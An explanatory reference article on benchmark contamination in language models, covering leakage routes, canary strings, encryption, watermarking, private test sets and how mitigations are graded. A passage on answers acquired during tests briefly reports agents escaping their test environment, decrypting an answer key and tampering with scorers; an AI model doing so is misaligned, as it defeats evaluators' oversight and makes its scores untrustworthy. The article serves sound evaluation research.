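# Mitigating benchmark contamination in language models: methods before training, at test time and in benchmark design, and the evidence for each

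## What benchmark contamination is and where it can be stopped

A benchmark is a set of questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare language models. A score is informative only if the model answered using the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Contamination occurs when the model instead gets information about the answers another way, most often because the questions, or close equivalents, were in its training text. A mitigation is any step that prevents contamination or reduces its effect on the score.

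*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced MATH, a collection of 12,500 high-school competition problems. One problem is to find how many whole numbers n above 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. The answer is seven, because n has to divide 24, and 24 has seven divisors above 1. This problem is also in MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems on which developers often report scores.

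Once a question like this is public, people copy it to problem lists, forums and code-sharing sites, and developers scrape the web for training text. *Llemma* (2023), which presents an open mathematics model, reports a search of that model's training text for MATH questions. About 7% of the test questions shared 30 consecutive words with a document, nearly always a web page. Of 100 such matches checked by hand, 49 had a worked solution that differed from the benchmark's but reached the same answer, and 41 had no solution.

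In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B only the first 40% of the question about 2^24. The model completed the question word for word, then worked out the answer, 7. Meta's similarly sized Llama 3.1-8B made up a different question about divisors and answered 16. The pattern held across MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each question, the mathematics version of the Qwen model completed 54.6% of the questions exactly and answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama. On a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, newly released at the time, the same Qwen model completed no questions exactly and answered 2% correctly.

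A model that can answer a question after reading only part of it will get the point whether or not it can do the mathematics, which inflates its score. It is hard to say by how much, because Qwen might well have solved many of these problems without having seen them before. Wu and colleagues also infer the leak from the model's output. They suspect it came from GitHub repositories that store the problems beside official solutions, but outsiders can't check because Qwen's training data are closed.

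### Duplicates, clean models and cutoffs

Measuring the inflation directly would require comparing a contaminated model, which has trained on the benchmark by accident or by an experimenter's design, with a clean model, which has not. A model can be contaminated for one benchmark and clean for another. The Qwen model looks contaminated for MATH-500 but clean for the newer LiveMathBench, presumably because LiveMathBench's questions were written after the model's training cutoff, the date after which no data entered its training.

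An exact duplicate is a training text that contains a test question word for word, apart from formatting. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search index over 46 terabytes of web text and found an exact duplicate of a question from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The question, about a firm that extends its credit period from 30 to 60 days, appeared on a website in a January 2025 crawl with the same four options, followed by the correct letter. It was not necessarily copied from the benchmark, because some benchmarks take their questions from the web. In other cases, a later quiz borrows from the benchmark, or a blog or paper prints a question as an example. Xu and colleagues also found questions that happen to match text already online.

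Semantic duplicates are harder to spot. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) define a semantic duplicate as a training text that differs from a test question in wording or framing but shares its logical core, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. For example, a task in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists. They found a training text that solves the same task with a function that calls itself, and the two programs share almost no lines. Contamination by such texts is called soft contamination, and Spiesberger and colleagues measured score gains from it too. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that solution fragments, discussion threads and synthetic data can also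 remain after a developer has deleted the test questions.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how broadly to define "contamination". In *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) formally define it as occurring when an item is in the test set and either that item or a surface transformation of it (synonyms, punctuation, an added prefix) is in the training set. They note that even the transformed case is open to debate, because it is hard to tell recall from reasoning there. Their definition excludes both the nested-list example and a model that looks up the answer during the test.

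### Five routes to the answer

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) defines contamination more broadly. It classifies cases by whether the answer information arrived in training or during the test and, if in training, by what the information was about. This gives five routes: direct, derivative, temporal, distributional and acquired.

Contamination takes the direct route when the question itself gets into the training data, as the one about 2^24 seems to have done. Paraphrased and translated versions of the question also count. The exposure is direct if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it.

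In the derivative route, a model learns the documents a benchmark was written from, rather than the benchmark itself. For example, researchers might write a private benchmark in clinical genetics from published case reports. Even if no question leaks, the model may remember the case reports from the web. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a similar case. SWE-bench Verified has 500 bug-fixing tasks from public code repositories, each with tests that the model does not see. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it knew from the release notes about the parameter and roughly which Django version had introduced it.

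Sometimes a benchmark question and its source are the same text. Another Django task starts from a public bug report, Grosse's *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, which describes the fault and suggests a fix that differs only slightly from the final one. OpenAI got Gemini 3 Flash to recite the description and the fix from little more than the task's identifier. This case has features of both the direct and the derivative route. The verbatim overlap suggests the direct route, but the rule of Angulo and colleagues points to the derivative one, because the bug report would have stayed public even if the benchmark had been private. Under either label, keeping the benchmark secret would have been too late to protect this task.

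In the temporal route, the training data contains an outcome that the model is asked to predict. For example, a question may ask a model to predict, from older evidence, which gene causes a disease. If the training cutoff falls after the gene's discovery, the model only has to remember it. This can happen even when the question is new, in which case a search for overlapping text will find nothing.

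In distributional contamination, what leaks is a pattern shared by many questions. Angulo and colleagues point to models that have learned the template of a word problem, so they solve newly written problems but fail when someone renames the characters, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. Semantic duplicates can be either direct or distributional contamination. A reworded copy of a test question counts as direct, while an independent exercise that happens to need the same trick, as the list-flattening function probably was, counts as distributional.

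Some contamination happens only during the test, when a model finds the answers while working. This mostly affects agents, which are models that can run commands or browse the web. When an agent has to fix a bug, the repository may still contain the later commit with the fix. An agent with web access may find the benchmark and its answers online. In the worst case, an agent breaks out of the environment meant to contain it, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. Tampering with the scoring program is a different problem, because the model doesn't learn the answer that way.

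Angulo and colleagues' central claim is that a private test set closes only the direct route. For the derivative, temporal and distributional routes, this follows almost from the definitions, since case reports, discoveries and templates are public whatever the benchmark's developers do. The claim is a little too strong for the acquired route, because keeping the answer key offline stops an agent from finding it by web search, though not from finding answers in the test environment. The claim is an argument about categories, and the paper's audit tests only whether outsiders can apply them.

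### Where one can act, and with what access

What a person can do about contamination depends on what they have access to. Corpus access means access to the training data, white-box access means access to the model's weights and internal signals, and black-box access means access to its outputs only. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, put training data and model internals together under "white-box", with a grey category for partial information such as token probabilities. Separating the corpus from the weights is more useful here, because many developers publish a model's weights but not its training data, as with Qwen2.5. Olmo 3, which Spiesberger and colleagues studied, is one of the few models whose data are also open.

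| Stage | Who can act | What they can do | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of the benchmark | The benchmark's authors | Withhold answers, encrypt the files, add a marker string | None |
| Preparation of training data | The model's developer | Search for test questions and delete them | Corpus |
| Scoring | Evaluators, or the developer | Leave leaked questions out; suppress memorised answers | Corpus, white-box or black-box, depending on the method |
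| Design of the next benchmark | Benchmark authors | Rewrite, replace or generate questions | None to write them; black-box to run models on them |
| The test run | Whoever runs the test | Cut network access, clean the environment, read transcripts | Black-box, plus control of the environment and its logs |

Benchmark authors can act first, but some of their measures depend on model developers. For example, authors can place a unique sequence of characters, usually called a canary string, in the test files so that developers can recognise the files and filter them out, but this helps only if developers look for the string.

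Only the developer can edit the training corpus, so filtering it is the developer's job. Outsiders can search public collections, and Xu and colleagues put a search page for their own collection online. A match proves that a question was on the web and available to scrape, but not that a particular closed model trained on it.

Evaluators' access varies most at the scoring stage. An evaluator with the training corpus can search it for the test questions, and one with the model's weights can inspect or alter how the model arrives at an answer. An evaluator with neither can still give the model half a question, as Wu and colleagues did, to see whether it can complete the rest.

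Benchmark designers can write new questions without access to any model, but if they rely on recent material, they need to know each model's training cutoff. For closed models, they have to rely on the date the developer states. Angulo and colleagues observe that later rounds of training make the cutoff even less clear. Evaluators are most independent during the test run, because they hold the transcripts and decide whether to leave network access on.

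Each stage can stop some routes better than others. A developer can delete a leaked MATH question from the training data without losing anything useful, but deleting every published case report, or every tutorial that flattens a list, would remove material a model should learn from. So the people who write the questions mostly have to deal with the derivative, temporal and distributional routes, for instance by requiring facts from several sources at once or by asking about events that are still undecided. The people running the test are responsible for preventing models from finding answers during it.

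### Static, inference-time and dynamic remedies

The methods also differ in what they change. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, distinguish between a clean model tested on the original questions, a contaminated model tested on the original questions, and a contaminated model tested on an updated version of them.

Static methods leave the questions unchanged and are meant to keep them out of the training data through encryption, withheld answers, marker strings and filtering. These steps have to be taken before training, because encrypting questions a model has already learned from does not correct its score. Chen and colleagues also count searching for leaked questions after training as a static method. This makes sense because the evaluator restores the separation between test and training data by dropping the questions found in both and scoring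 the model on the rest.

Inference-time methods are used on a model that has already seen the benchmark questions. The evaluator intervenes while the model is answering so that it relies less on what it memorised, hoping to recover the score that a version never trained on the questions would have got. For a commercial model, that version usually does not exist, so the evaluator cannot check the corrected score against it. Evaluators also have to repeat the correction for each model.

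Dynamic methods change the test questions so that remembered answers no longer fit, but they leave the model as contaminated as before. The new questions may be rewritten versions of the old ones, fresh ones from recent material, or the output of a program that fills a template with new numbers. These methods work even when the evaluator knows nothing about the model. Unlike encryption and filtering, however, they can make a question easier or harder, or change what it tests, in which case a lower score does not show that the higher one came from memorization.

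Papers do not always classify these methods the same way. Cheng and colleagues' survey lists Inference-Time Decontamination, which rewrites material the model may have memorised, as a preventive measure. Chen and colleagues' survey lists it among dynamic benchmarks, and Sun and colleagues treat it as a benchmark update in their experiments.

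## How mitigations are tested and how their evidence is graded

Commercial models rarely have a clean version to compare them with, so most studies of mitigations contaminate a model deliberately. Researchers record a clean model's answers to the benchmark, then fine-tune the model by training it a little further on the benchmark's questions and answers. They then apply the mitigation and compare the results with the clean model's.

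The experiment depends on starting with an uncontaminated model. Sun and colleagues ran three contamination detectors on 14 models and kept the ten that passed every detector on all five of their benchmarks. They then contaminated each model in two ways. For mild contamination, they mixed the benchmark with 20,000 ordinary instruction-following examples and trained on the mixture once, to imitate an accidental leak. For intensive contamination, they trained on the benchmark alone three times, as a developer who wanted to cheat might. Afterwards they checked that accuracy had generally risen and that the models still got over 90% of their previously correct answers right and predicted other text as well as before. Earlier studies that compared clean and mitigated accuracy had not confirmed that their models were clean, so their "clean" scores may already have reflected some contamination.

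Fine-tuning also gives a model practice with the question type and answer format, which can raise its score without any leak. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) gave both their clean and contaminated models this practice. They trained the clean model on 660 practice questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, then trained it further on 660 of the 1,319 test questions to make the contaminated model.

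This design suits methods that rewrite questions or suppress memorised answers. Properly testing a filter for training data takes far more compute, because it means training one model with the filter and another without it. If an agent might look up answers during the test, evaluators can simply compare runs with and without that access.

### Why accuracy alone misleads

A fall in a contaminated model's accuracy, which some studies count as a successful mitigation, means little without the clean model's score. Suppose a contaminated model scores 80% on the original questions and 65% on a rewritten version. If the clean model scored 50% on the original questions, half of the inflation remains. If it scored 75%, the rewriting has probably made the questions harder.

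Other studies check whether the contaminated model's accuracy on the changed benchmark matches the clean model's accuracy on the original. This is better, but two models can have the same accuracy while answering different questions correctly. Sun and colleagues therefore compare results question by question, using two measures.

Let M be the clean model, D the original benchmark, D^S the version changed by strategy S, and M^D the same model after training on D. R(M,D) is the list of M's results on D, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. H is the share of entries in which two such lists differ. Then:

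Fidelity = 1 - H(R(M,D), R(M,D^S))

Resistance = 1 - H(R(M,D^S), R(M^D,D^S))

Fidelity is the share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result before and after the change. Resistance is the share of changed questions on which training on the original benchmark makes no difference to the result. Here is a case with five questions:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
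| Clean model, original questions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Clean model, changed questions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| Contaminated model, changed questions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 40% |

Accuracy is 40% in all three rows, so this mitigation would get a perfect score under accuracy matching. But the first two rows differ on questions 2 and 4, which makes fidelity 1 - 2/5 = 0.6. The last two rows differ on questions 1 and 5, so resistance is also 0.6. The first and last rows, the two that accuracy matching compares, agree only on question 3. Both 0.6 scores are only slightly above the 0.52 that two unrelated lists with 40% correct answers would get on average (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6).

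A mitigation needs to score well on both fidelity and resistance, since either is easy to maximise alone. Leaving the benchmark unchanged gives a fidelity of 1. Replacing a mathematics test with history questions would probably give high resistance, but the test would no longer measure mathematics. Low fidelity is a reason to check the new questions, though they may still be sound.

A mitigation's resistance has to be compared with that of the unchanged benchmark. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the unchanged MMLU had an average resistance of 0.882 after mild contamination, because training on the questions changed only about 12% of the results. None of the 20 rewriting strategies they tested had significantly higher resistance than the unchanged version on all five benchmarks.

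Chance can also change results. When Hou and colleagues twice sampled one answer per question from the same clean model, the results differed on 19% of the questions, so the model would have had a fidelity of only 0.81 to itself. When they sampled 50 answers per question to estimate the model's probability of solving each one, two such estimates differed by only about 4 percentage points on average. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem on multiple-choice tests by taking the option the model gives the highest probability, instead of sampling.

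Fidelity can't be used to grade methods that suppress memorised answers, because these methods don't change the questions. Hou and colleagues instead compare how often the treated model and the clean model solve each question. They group the questions by the clean model's success rate, average the gaps within each group, and then average across groups. The grouping matters when the clean model is weak. Their clean version of Llama-2-7B failed nearly a quarter of the GSM8K questions on every attempt, so a method that made the contaminated model fail everything would match it perfectly on those. Without grouping, this useless method had an average gap of 0.219, which looked better than the 0.379 for no treatment. With grouping, it came out worst, at 0.490 compared with 0.326 for no treatment.

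They also found errors cancelling out in a real method, LNE-blocking, which disrupts a model's answers more strongly the more contaminated a question seems. Its overall accuracy differed from the clean model's by only about 2 percentage points, compared with 32 for no treatment, because it left too much inflation on some questions and pushed others below the clean level by a similar amount (0.104 and 0.084 when averaged over all questions). On the grouped measure it scored 0.293, barely better than no treatment.

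In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) aim only to recover the clean model's overall accuracy, which may be all a leaderboard needs. Matching that accuracy is the right test for this purpose. However, a method can pass it because its errors on individual questions cancel out, and they may not cancel out on another model or benchmark. A method that is right question by question avoids this problem.

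### Does deliberate fine-tuning resemble a real leak?

Most real leaks presumably happen in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from web text. The leaked questions are then a tiny part of the data, and the model may train on much more text after seeing them. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, leaked questions made up about a quarter of the examples in a short final round of training, which went through the data five times. If models forget most leaked questions as training continues, this kind of experiment exaggerates the problem.

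Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, tested this by training models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch. They inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the training text 4, 12, 36 or 144 times (they give 32 instead of 36 in their results) and held out another 10,000 questions for comparison. They measured training length in "Chinchillas". One Chinchilla is about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule of thumb for the best use of a fixed computing budget.

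When models were trained on the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens, even a few copies of a benchmark question in the training data raised accuracy substantially. The largest model correctly answered 52% of the questions that were not in its training data, 68% of those that appeared four times and 95% of those that appeared 144 times. The effect shrank with longer training. For the smallest model, 12 copies raised accuracy by 18 percentage points at twice the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens but made no measurable difference at 15 times that number.

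In another run with the smallest model, Bordt and colleagues put all the copies of the leaked questions between the first and second Chinchilla. After one more Chinchilla of clean text, the model still did better on all the leaked questions. After five more, the advantage was gone, even for questions it had seen 144 times. This depended on the text being new, since part of the advantage remained when they trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead.

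They then inserted four copies of four benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. The difference was no longer significant on two of the benchmarks and was about 2 points on the other two.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks a model's weights slightly at each training step. If the learning rate at step i is γ_i and the weight decay is λ, each step multiplies the existing weights by (1 - γ_i λ). Over many steps, the product of these factors approaches zero, and so does the direct contribution of an early update. In the experiments, models forgot even faster than this product shrinks. Bordt and colleagues infer that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3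 405B the first 10%. These estimates are rough because early updates also influence later ones.

Their experiments cover only exact copies, pre-training and models of up to 7 billion parameters. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. The results suggest that the effect of heavy contamination can persist through long training. At the end, four copies of a test question raised accuracy by about one percentage point, but 144 copies still raised it by 19.

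### Leaks that last

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, found much larger lasting effects in translation. They first removed test examples that already overlapped with the training text. They then trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens, adding 1, 10 or 100 copies of test sentences with their translations, either at one point in training or spread over much of it. They scored the models' translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a reference translation. By the end of training, the leak had inflated scores by up to 30 points for the larger model and about 9 for the smaller one. Scores on the following year's test, which had not leaked, rose far less, so most of the inflation did not come from better translation.

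The length of training explains some of the difference between this result and Bordt and colleagues'. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 325 billion tokens are only about two Chinchillas, too few for the forgetting that Bordt and colleagues saw after five. But for the smaller model they are about 16 Chinchillas, and the effect of contamination still persisted. The number and timing of the copies probably matter too. Kocyigit and colleagues used up to 100 copies, and the effect lasted best when they spread the copies through training. Bordt and colleagues likewise found that models retained evenly spread questions best. Points of BLEU are also not comparable with points of accuracy, because a partly memorized translation still earns some credit.

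In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the training text contained inserted material, including test questions. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller training set of 100 billion tokens, but a single copy of the test questions raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks. The effect was weaker with 500 billion training tokens. In a set of smaller models, text that appeared only in the first quarter of training was forgotten, while text that appeared only in the last quarter was memorized more strongly than text spread throughout. This last finding conflicts with the other two studies, so it is unclear whether late or evenly spread leaks do more harm.

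Leaked test data that a model seems to have forgotten may only be dormant. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued pre-training four models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens, with five copies of two test sets near the start. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as the clean ones. Both groups then went through post-training, the later phase in which developers tune a model for its tasks, on data without leaks. Afterwards, the gap between the groups exceeded 2 percentage points in nearly every case and reached 4 in one.

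These gaps are small, though. On a 1,319-question test such as GSM8K, Kocyigit and Yildirim's formula gives a margin of error of 3.5 to 4 points for accuracies between 30% and 70%. The best evidence for the gaps is how consistently they appeared, and more runs of each model would help. Some of the difference may also reflect real learning. After reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the contaminated models also did somewhat better on a related test that had not leaked, but they had almost no such advantage after supervised fine-tuning, which trains on worked solutions.

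Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained very small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on text containing up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. They too found that fresh text diluted the effect of contamination. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate practice problems made the test solutions easier to predict for models trained on fewer than 10 copies, but harder for those trained on more, apparently because these models forgot what they had memorised. Post-training therefore doesn't always restore the effect of contamination. This doesn't quite contradict Kocyigit and Yildirim, who used only five copies and measured the gap to a clean model.

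Fine-tuning experiments seem to imitate late or heavy leaks reasonably well, but not leaks of a few copies early in a long training run. They can show whether a mitigation works against strong memorisation, but not how inflated a typical commercial model's score is.

Tests on intensively fine-tuned models may also make some methods look better than they are. Many corrections first have to detect what the model has memorised, which is easiest when contamination is heavy. Wei and colleagues, in their work on correcting scores, tried several detectors on a contaminated Hubble model. On MMLU questions that the model had seen 64 or 256 times, the detectors distinguished leaked from clean questions almost perfectly. On questions it had seen once, the best detector ranked a leaked question above a clean one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A method that works on an intensively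 fine-tuned model could therefore fail when contamination is light.

Comparisons between methods may be more reliable. Sun and colleagues found that strategies that did well under mild contamination also tended to do well under intensive contamination, although they introduced both levels by fine-tuning. A more realistic test would use pairs like the Hubble models, where one model was contaminated during pre-training and a matching clean model is available.

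### Evidence levels

A search found no published scale that grades how well mitigations have been tested. Angulo and colleagues come closest, but they sort types of contamination by which mitigations fail against them and do not grade the evidence for each mitigation. This reference therefore uses its own four levels, described below.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone has proposed the method, but nobody has measured its effect on contaminated scores |
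| 2 | Its own authors have measured the effect on deliberately contaminated models |
| 3 | An independent team has measured the effect, or someone has measured it on naturally occurring contamination |
| 4 | Both conditions of level 3 hold |

Level 4 requires evidence from both an independent team's staged leak and naturally occurring contamination, because each makes up for the other's weakness. A team that stages its own leak has a clean model to compare with, but the leak may be unrealistic. Naturally occurring contamination is realistic, but there is usually no clean version of the same model for comparison, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A fall in accuracy without a comparison does not count as a measured effect at any level.

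"Independent" means that the testers did not help to develop the method. Hou and colleagues tested three existing methods for suppressing memorised answers. Two of them, TED and shortcut neuron patching, came from other teams, so this test puts them at level 3. The test is not independent for the third, LNE-blocking, because three of the four testers had also worked on that method. Hou and colleagues were also promoting their own new method, which gave them some reason to want the older ones to do badly. The levels do not account for that kind of interest.

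Bordt and colleagues note that many developers have adopted OpenAI's GPT-3 check for overlapping runs of words. This wide use is evidence that the check is practical, but not that it finds most of the contamination or that the scores are right once the flagged questions are removed.

A method can reach a high level and still not work. Most of the rewriting strategies that Sun and colleagues tested came from other teams and so reach level 3, but the evidence mostly shows that they do little. A level 2 method with a large measured effect may be the better choice, though its authors chose the models, the leak and the measure. The levels also don't account for the size of the models or the realism of the leak, so a test on one small fine-tuned model can get the same grade as a test on ten large ones.

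## Keeping test questions secret, marked or encrypted

Benchmark authors have the most control before release, when they can still decide who gets the questions and in what form. In *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) set out what individual researchers can do at that point. They assume that model developers sincerely want to keep test questions out of their training data, but that the crawlers that collect web pages for training will pick the questions up anyway. They treat any question a crawler could have reached as contaminated.

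Some benchmark creators already published their questions but kept the answers on a server that scored submissions. Jacovi and colleagues consider this only a partial defence, because somebody may later post the questions with answers, or a model developer may pay people to answer them without realising they belong to a benchmark. Researchers also tend to avoid the server. For five datasets with this kind of leaderboard, the developers of an average of 4.2 models per dataset had cited the dataset but used its public development questions instead of submitting results.

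### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique marker that authors put in a benchmark's files. It works only if model developers search their training corpus for it and delete every document that contains it. The idea spread with BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tasks from 2022. Many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own canaries so that one search would find them all. A canary doesn't protect a question that has been copied without the string, for example into a forum post.

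Anyone can test whether a developer has filtered out the canary string by asking the model to recite it with web search switched off. Nobody could guess the string, so a model that gets it right must have seen it in training. According to the forum post *reasons to care about canary strings*, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced the BIG-bench string, as did Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025.

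Dave Orr of Google has confirmed that the company chooses not to filter on canary strings. A commenter on the post with direct knowledge of Gemini said that Google instead searches for the text of the benchmark questions, whether or not a canary string is present. The commenter thinks this filter is stronger but would use both. Claude's case is more puzzling, because Anthropic's public statements suggest that it does filter on canary strings.

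A model that recites the canary string must have trained on at least one document containing it. That document may have been a blog post about canaries rather than a test file, so the recitations don't show that these models saw BIG-bench questions. Either way, developers did not remove every document containing the string, so benchmark authors can't count on them to do so. Jacovi and colleagues cite a 2023 report in which OpenAI found BIG-bench too contaminated to use.

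### Encryption, licences and gated downloads

Jacovi and colleagues mainly recommend encrypting test data by putting the files in a password-protected archive and publishing the password next to it. A researcher can open the archive in seconds, but a crawler gets only scrambled data. Compression without a password is not enough, because some crawling systems unpack files automatically.

Unlike a canary, encryption requires no action from the developer training a model, as long as the developer doesn't decrypt the file and train on it. But anyone else who decrypts the file can undo the protection by posting a single readable copy on a public site. An agent that can browse the web and run code can also use a published key to decrypt the file, and one such agent has decrypted an answer key during a test.

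To discourage people from sharing decrypted copies, Jacovi and colleagues suggest a "no derivatives" licence, which lets people share the files only unchanged. They admit that a decrypted copy may not legally count as a derivative, and they see the licence as a request to honest users. A licence could also forbid training on the data outright. Both approaches depend on developers checking the licence and following it, which a crawler doesn't do by itself.

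A gated download requires the user to log in or accept conditions before getting the file. This stops an ordinary crawler without any effort by the developer, but not a user who downloads the questions and posts them elsewhere. Gating and encryption also fail if the questions are readable somewhere else. Dataset sites often show a preview of the first rows, and papers print example questions with their answers, so Jacovi and colleagues ask dataset sites and papers to show no examples, or only ones that have already leaked.

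These claims rest on reasoning rather than experiments. Encryption very plausibly prevents a model from learning the questions by training on the encrypted file, but how much it lowers contamination in practice depends on how often people repost the questions unencrypted. Nobody seems to have compared similar benchmarks released with and without encryption.

### Watermarks that make training provable

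Benchmark developers can watermark test questions by changing the wording slightly, so that a model trained on them picks up a statistical pattern that the developers can test for later. The watermark doesn't keep the questions out of training.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, had a language model rephrase every question. At each step, they made the model more likely to choose a token from a "green list", a random half of the vocabulary determined by a secret key and the two preceding tokens. To test a suspect model, they fed it the watermarked questions and counted how often its predicted next token was green. A model that has never seen the questions should predict green tokens about half the time.

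They then trained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens, with different numbers of copies of three benchmarks. Four copies raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. At that level, the test gave a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme from a clean model) of about 0.001 for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The p-value was about 0.000002 for a selection from MMLU and 0.06 for the smaller ARC-Challenge, which is weak evidence of contamination. With 16 copies, accuracy rose by 18 to 25 points and all three p-values were below one in a trillion.

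These models were trained on about half the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, and the leaks came in the middle half of training. Longer training would probably weaken both the watermark and the inflation in scores. That may not matter much, because Sander and colleagues found similar p-values in models of different sizes for a given rise in accuracy. This suggests that the watermark weakens roughly when the inflation does.

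Their test needs the suspect model's next-token predictions and its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and companies often provide neither. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, therefore designed a watermark that they can detect from ordinary output. They draw 250 random pairs of fairly common words, such as "primarily" and "occurs", and keep the list secret. A language model then edits the questions so that the two words of a pair appear together more often. To detect the watermark, they send the suspect model the prompt "Please generate a QA question" 20,000 times and measure how strongly the two words of each pair are correlated across the outputs.

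For every possible pair, they subtract the correlation in the original, unwatermarked dataset and check whether the difference reaches a threshold. Let N be the number of possible pairs, K the number that reach the threshold, d the number of secret pairs, and X the number of secret pairs that reach it. The p-value is:

p = P(Z ≥ X), where Z ~ Hypergeometric(N, K, d)

The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of drawing a given number of marked balls when d balls are drawn from an urn of N balls, K of them marked. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible pairs reach the threshold, and 10 of the 1,000 are secret. A clean model's outputs are unrelated to the secret list, so on average one secret pair would be among the 100. If five are, the p-value is about 0.0015.

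The guarantee is that for a clean model and any significance level α:

P(p ≤ α) ≤ α

If the authors call a model contaminated only when p is at most 0.01, they will wrongly flag a clean model at most 1% of the time. Testing 100 clean models at this level should therefore produce up to one false alarm on average. The 1% limit holds for any architecture or training method, because the randomness comes from the authors' draw of the secret pairs and not from an assumption about the model. The threshold doesn't limit how often the test misses a contaminated model, and a low p-value doesn't measure how much the score rose.

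Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 watermarked questions at a time. They detected the watermark in 58 of 60 runs at a significance level of 0.05. When the questions made up only 0.7% of the fine-tuning tokens, the test still worked on the two larger models but not on the two smaller ones. They didn't test pre-training, where the questions would usually make up a far smaller share of the tokens.

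They also tested other teams' watermarks. The green-list test, given access to next-token predictions, reached a median p-value below 0.05 in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. With generated text alone, it detected only 10 of 60 leaks. STAMP, which compares how well a model predicts the published wording and secret rewordings of it, flagged clean models more often than its stated error rate allows.

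Rewording a question can change its answer. In an evaluation judged by a language model, the word-pair edits preserved the answer in 96% of MMLU questions, compared with 82% to 84% for two methods that rephrase the whole question. Average scores barely changed, but even with the word-pair edits, about 4 questions in 100 may no longer have the right answer. Neither method can help with questions that are already public, and a developer who wants to cheat can remove the watermark by paraphrasing the questions.

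### Private test sets and who runs them

Benchmark authors who don't want to rely on crawlers or developers can keep their questions private. They then need a way to test models on them, and model owners usually want to keep their weights private too. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) presents a system with five ways to do this and reports timings for three. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B on a language test with 5,153 questions.

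| Set-up | Whom the others must trust | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| The authors send the questions to the company's model | The company, not to train on them | Not timed |
| The authors run an open-weight model themselves | The authors, to report the score correctly | Not timed |
| A third party receives both the model and the questions | The third party | 0.0530 seconds |
| Both sides send encrypted files to a secure processor whose contents even its host can't read | The maker of the hardware | 0.0535 seconds |
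| The two sides compute the result jointly on encrypted data | Nobody with the data, but both must follow the protocol | 12.3 seconds |

The secure processor adds only about 1% to the running time. Joint computation takes about 230 times as long as using the third party and requires the two sides to exchange 199 terabytes of data. That may be practical for short answers from a small model, but probably not for a frontier model that writes thousands of tokens per question.

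Rajore and colleagues measured speed, not contamination. A model can't train on questions that never reach its developer, so the protection needs little testing in this respect. It is harder to persuade the model's owner to take part, and a company that allows evaluation only through its own interface will see every question.

Testing a company's model even once can end the secrecy, because the questions are sent to the company. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey which found that 42% of the papers reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 through interfaces whose terms allowed training on users' input. The exposed data totalled 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. Outsiders can't tell whether any of it was used for training. Jacovi and colleagues recommend refusing to test a closed model until its owner offers a way to exclude the data from training.

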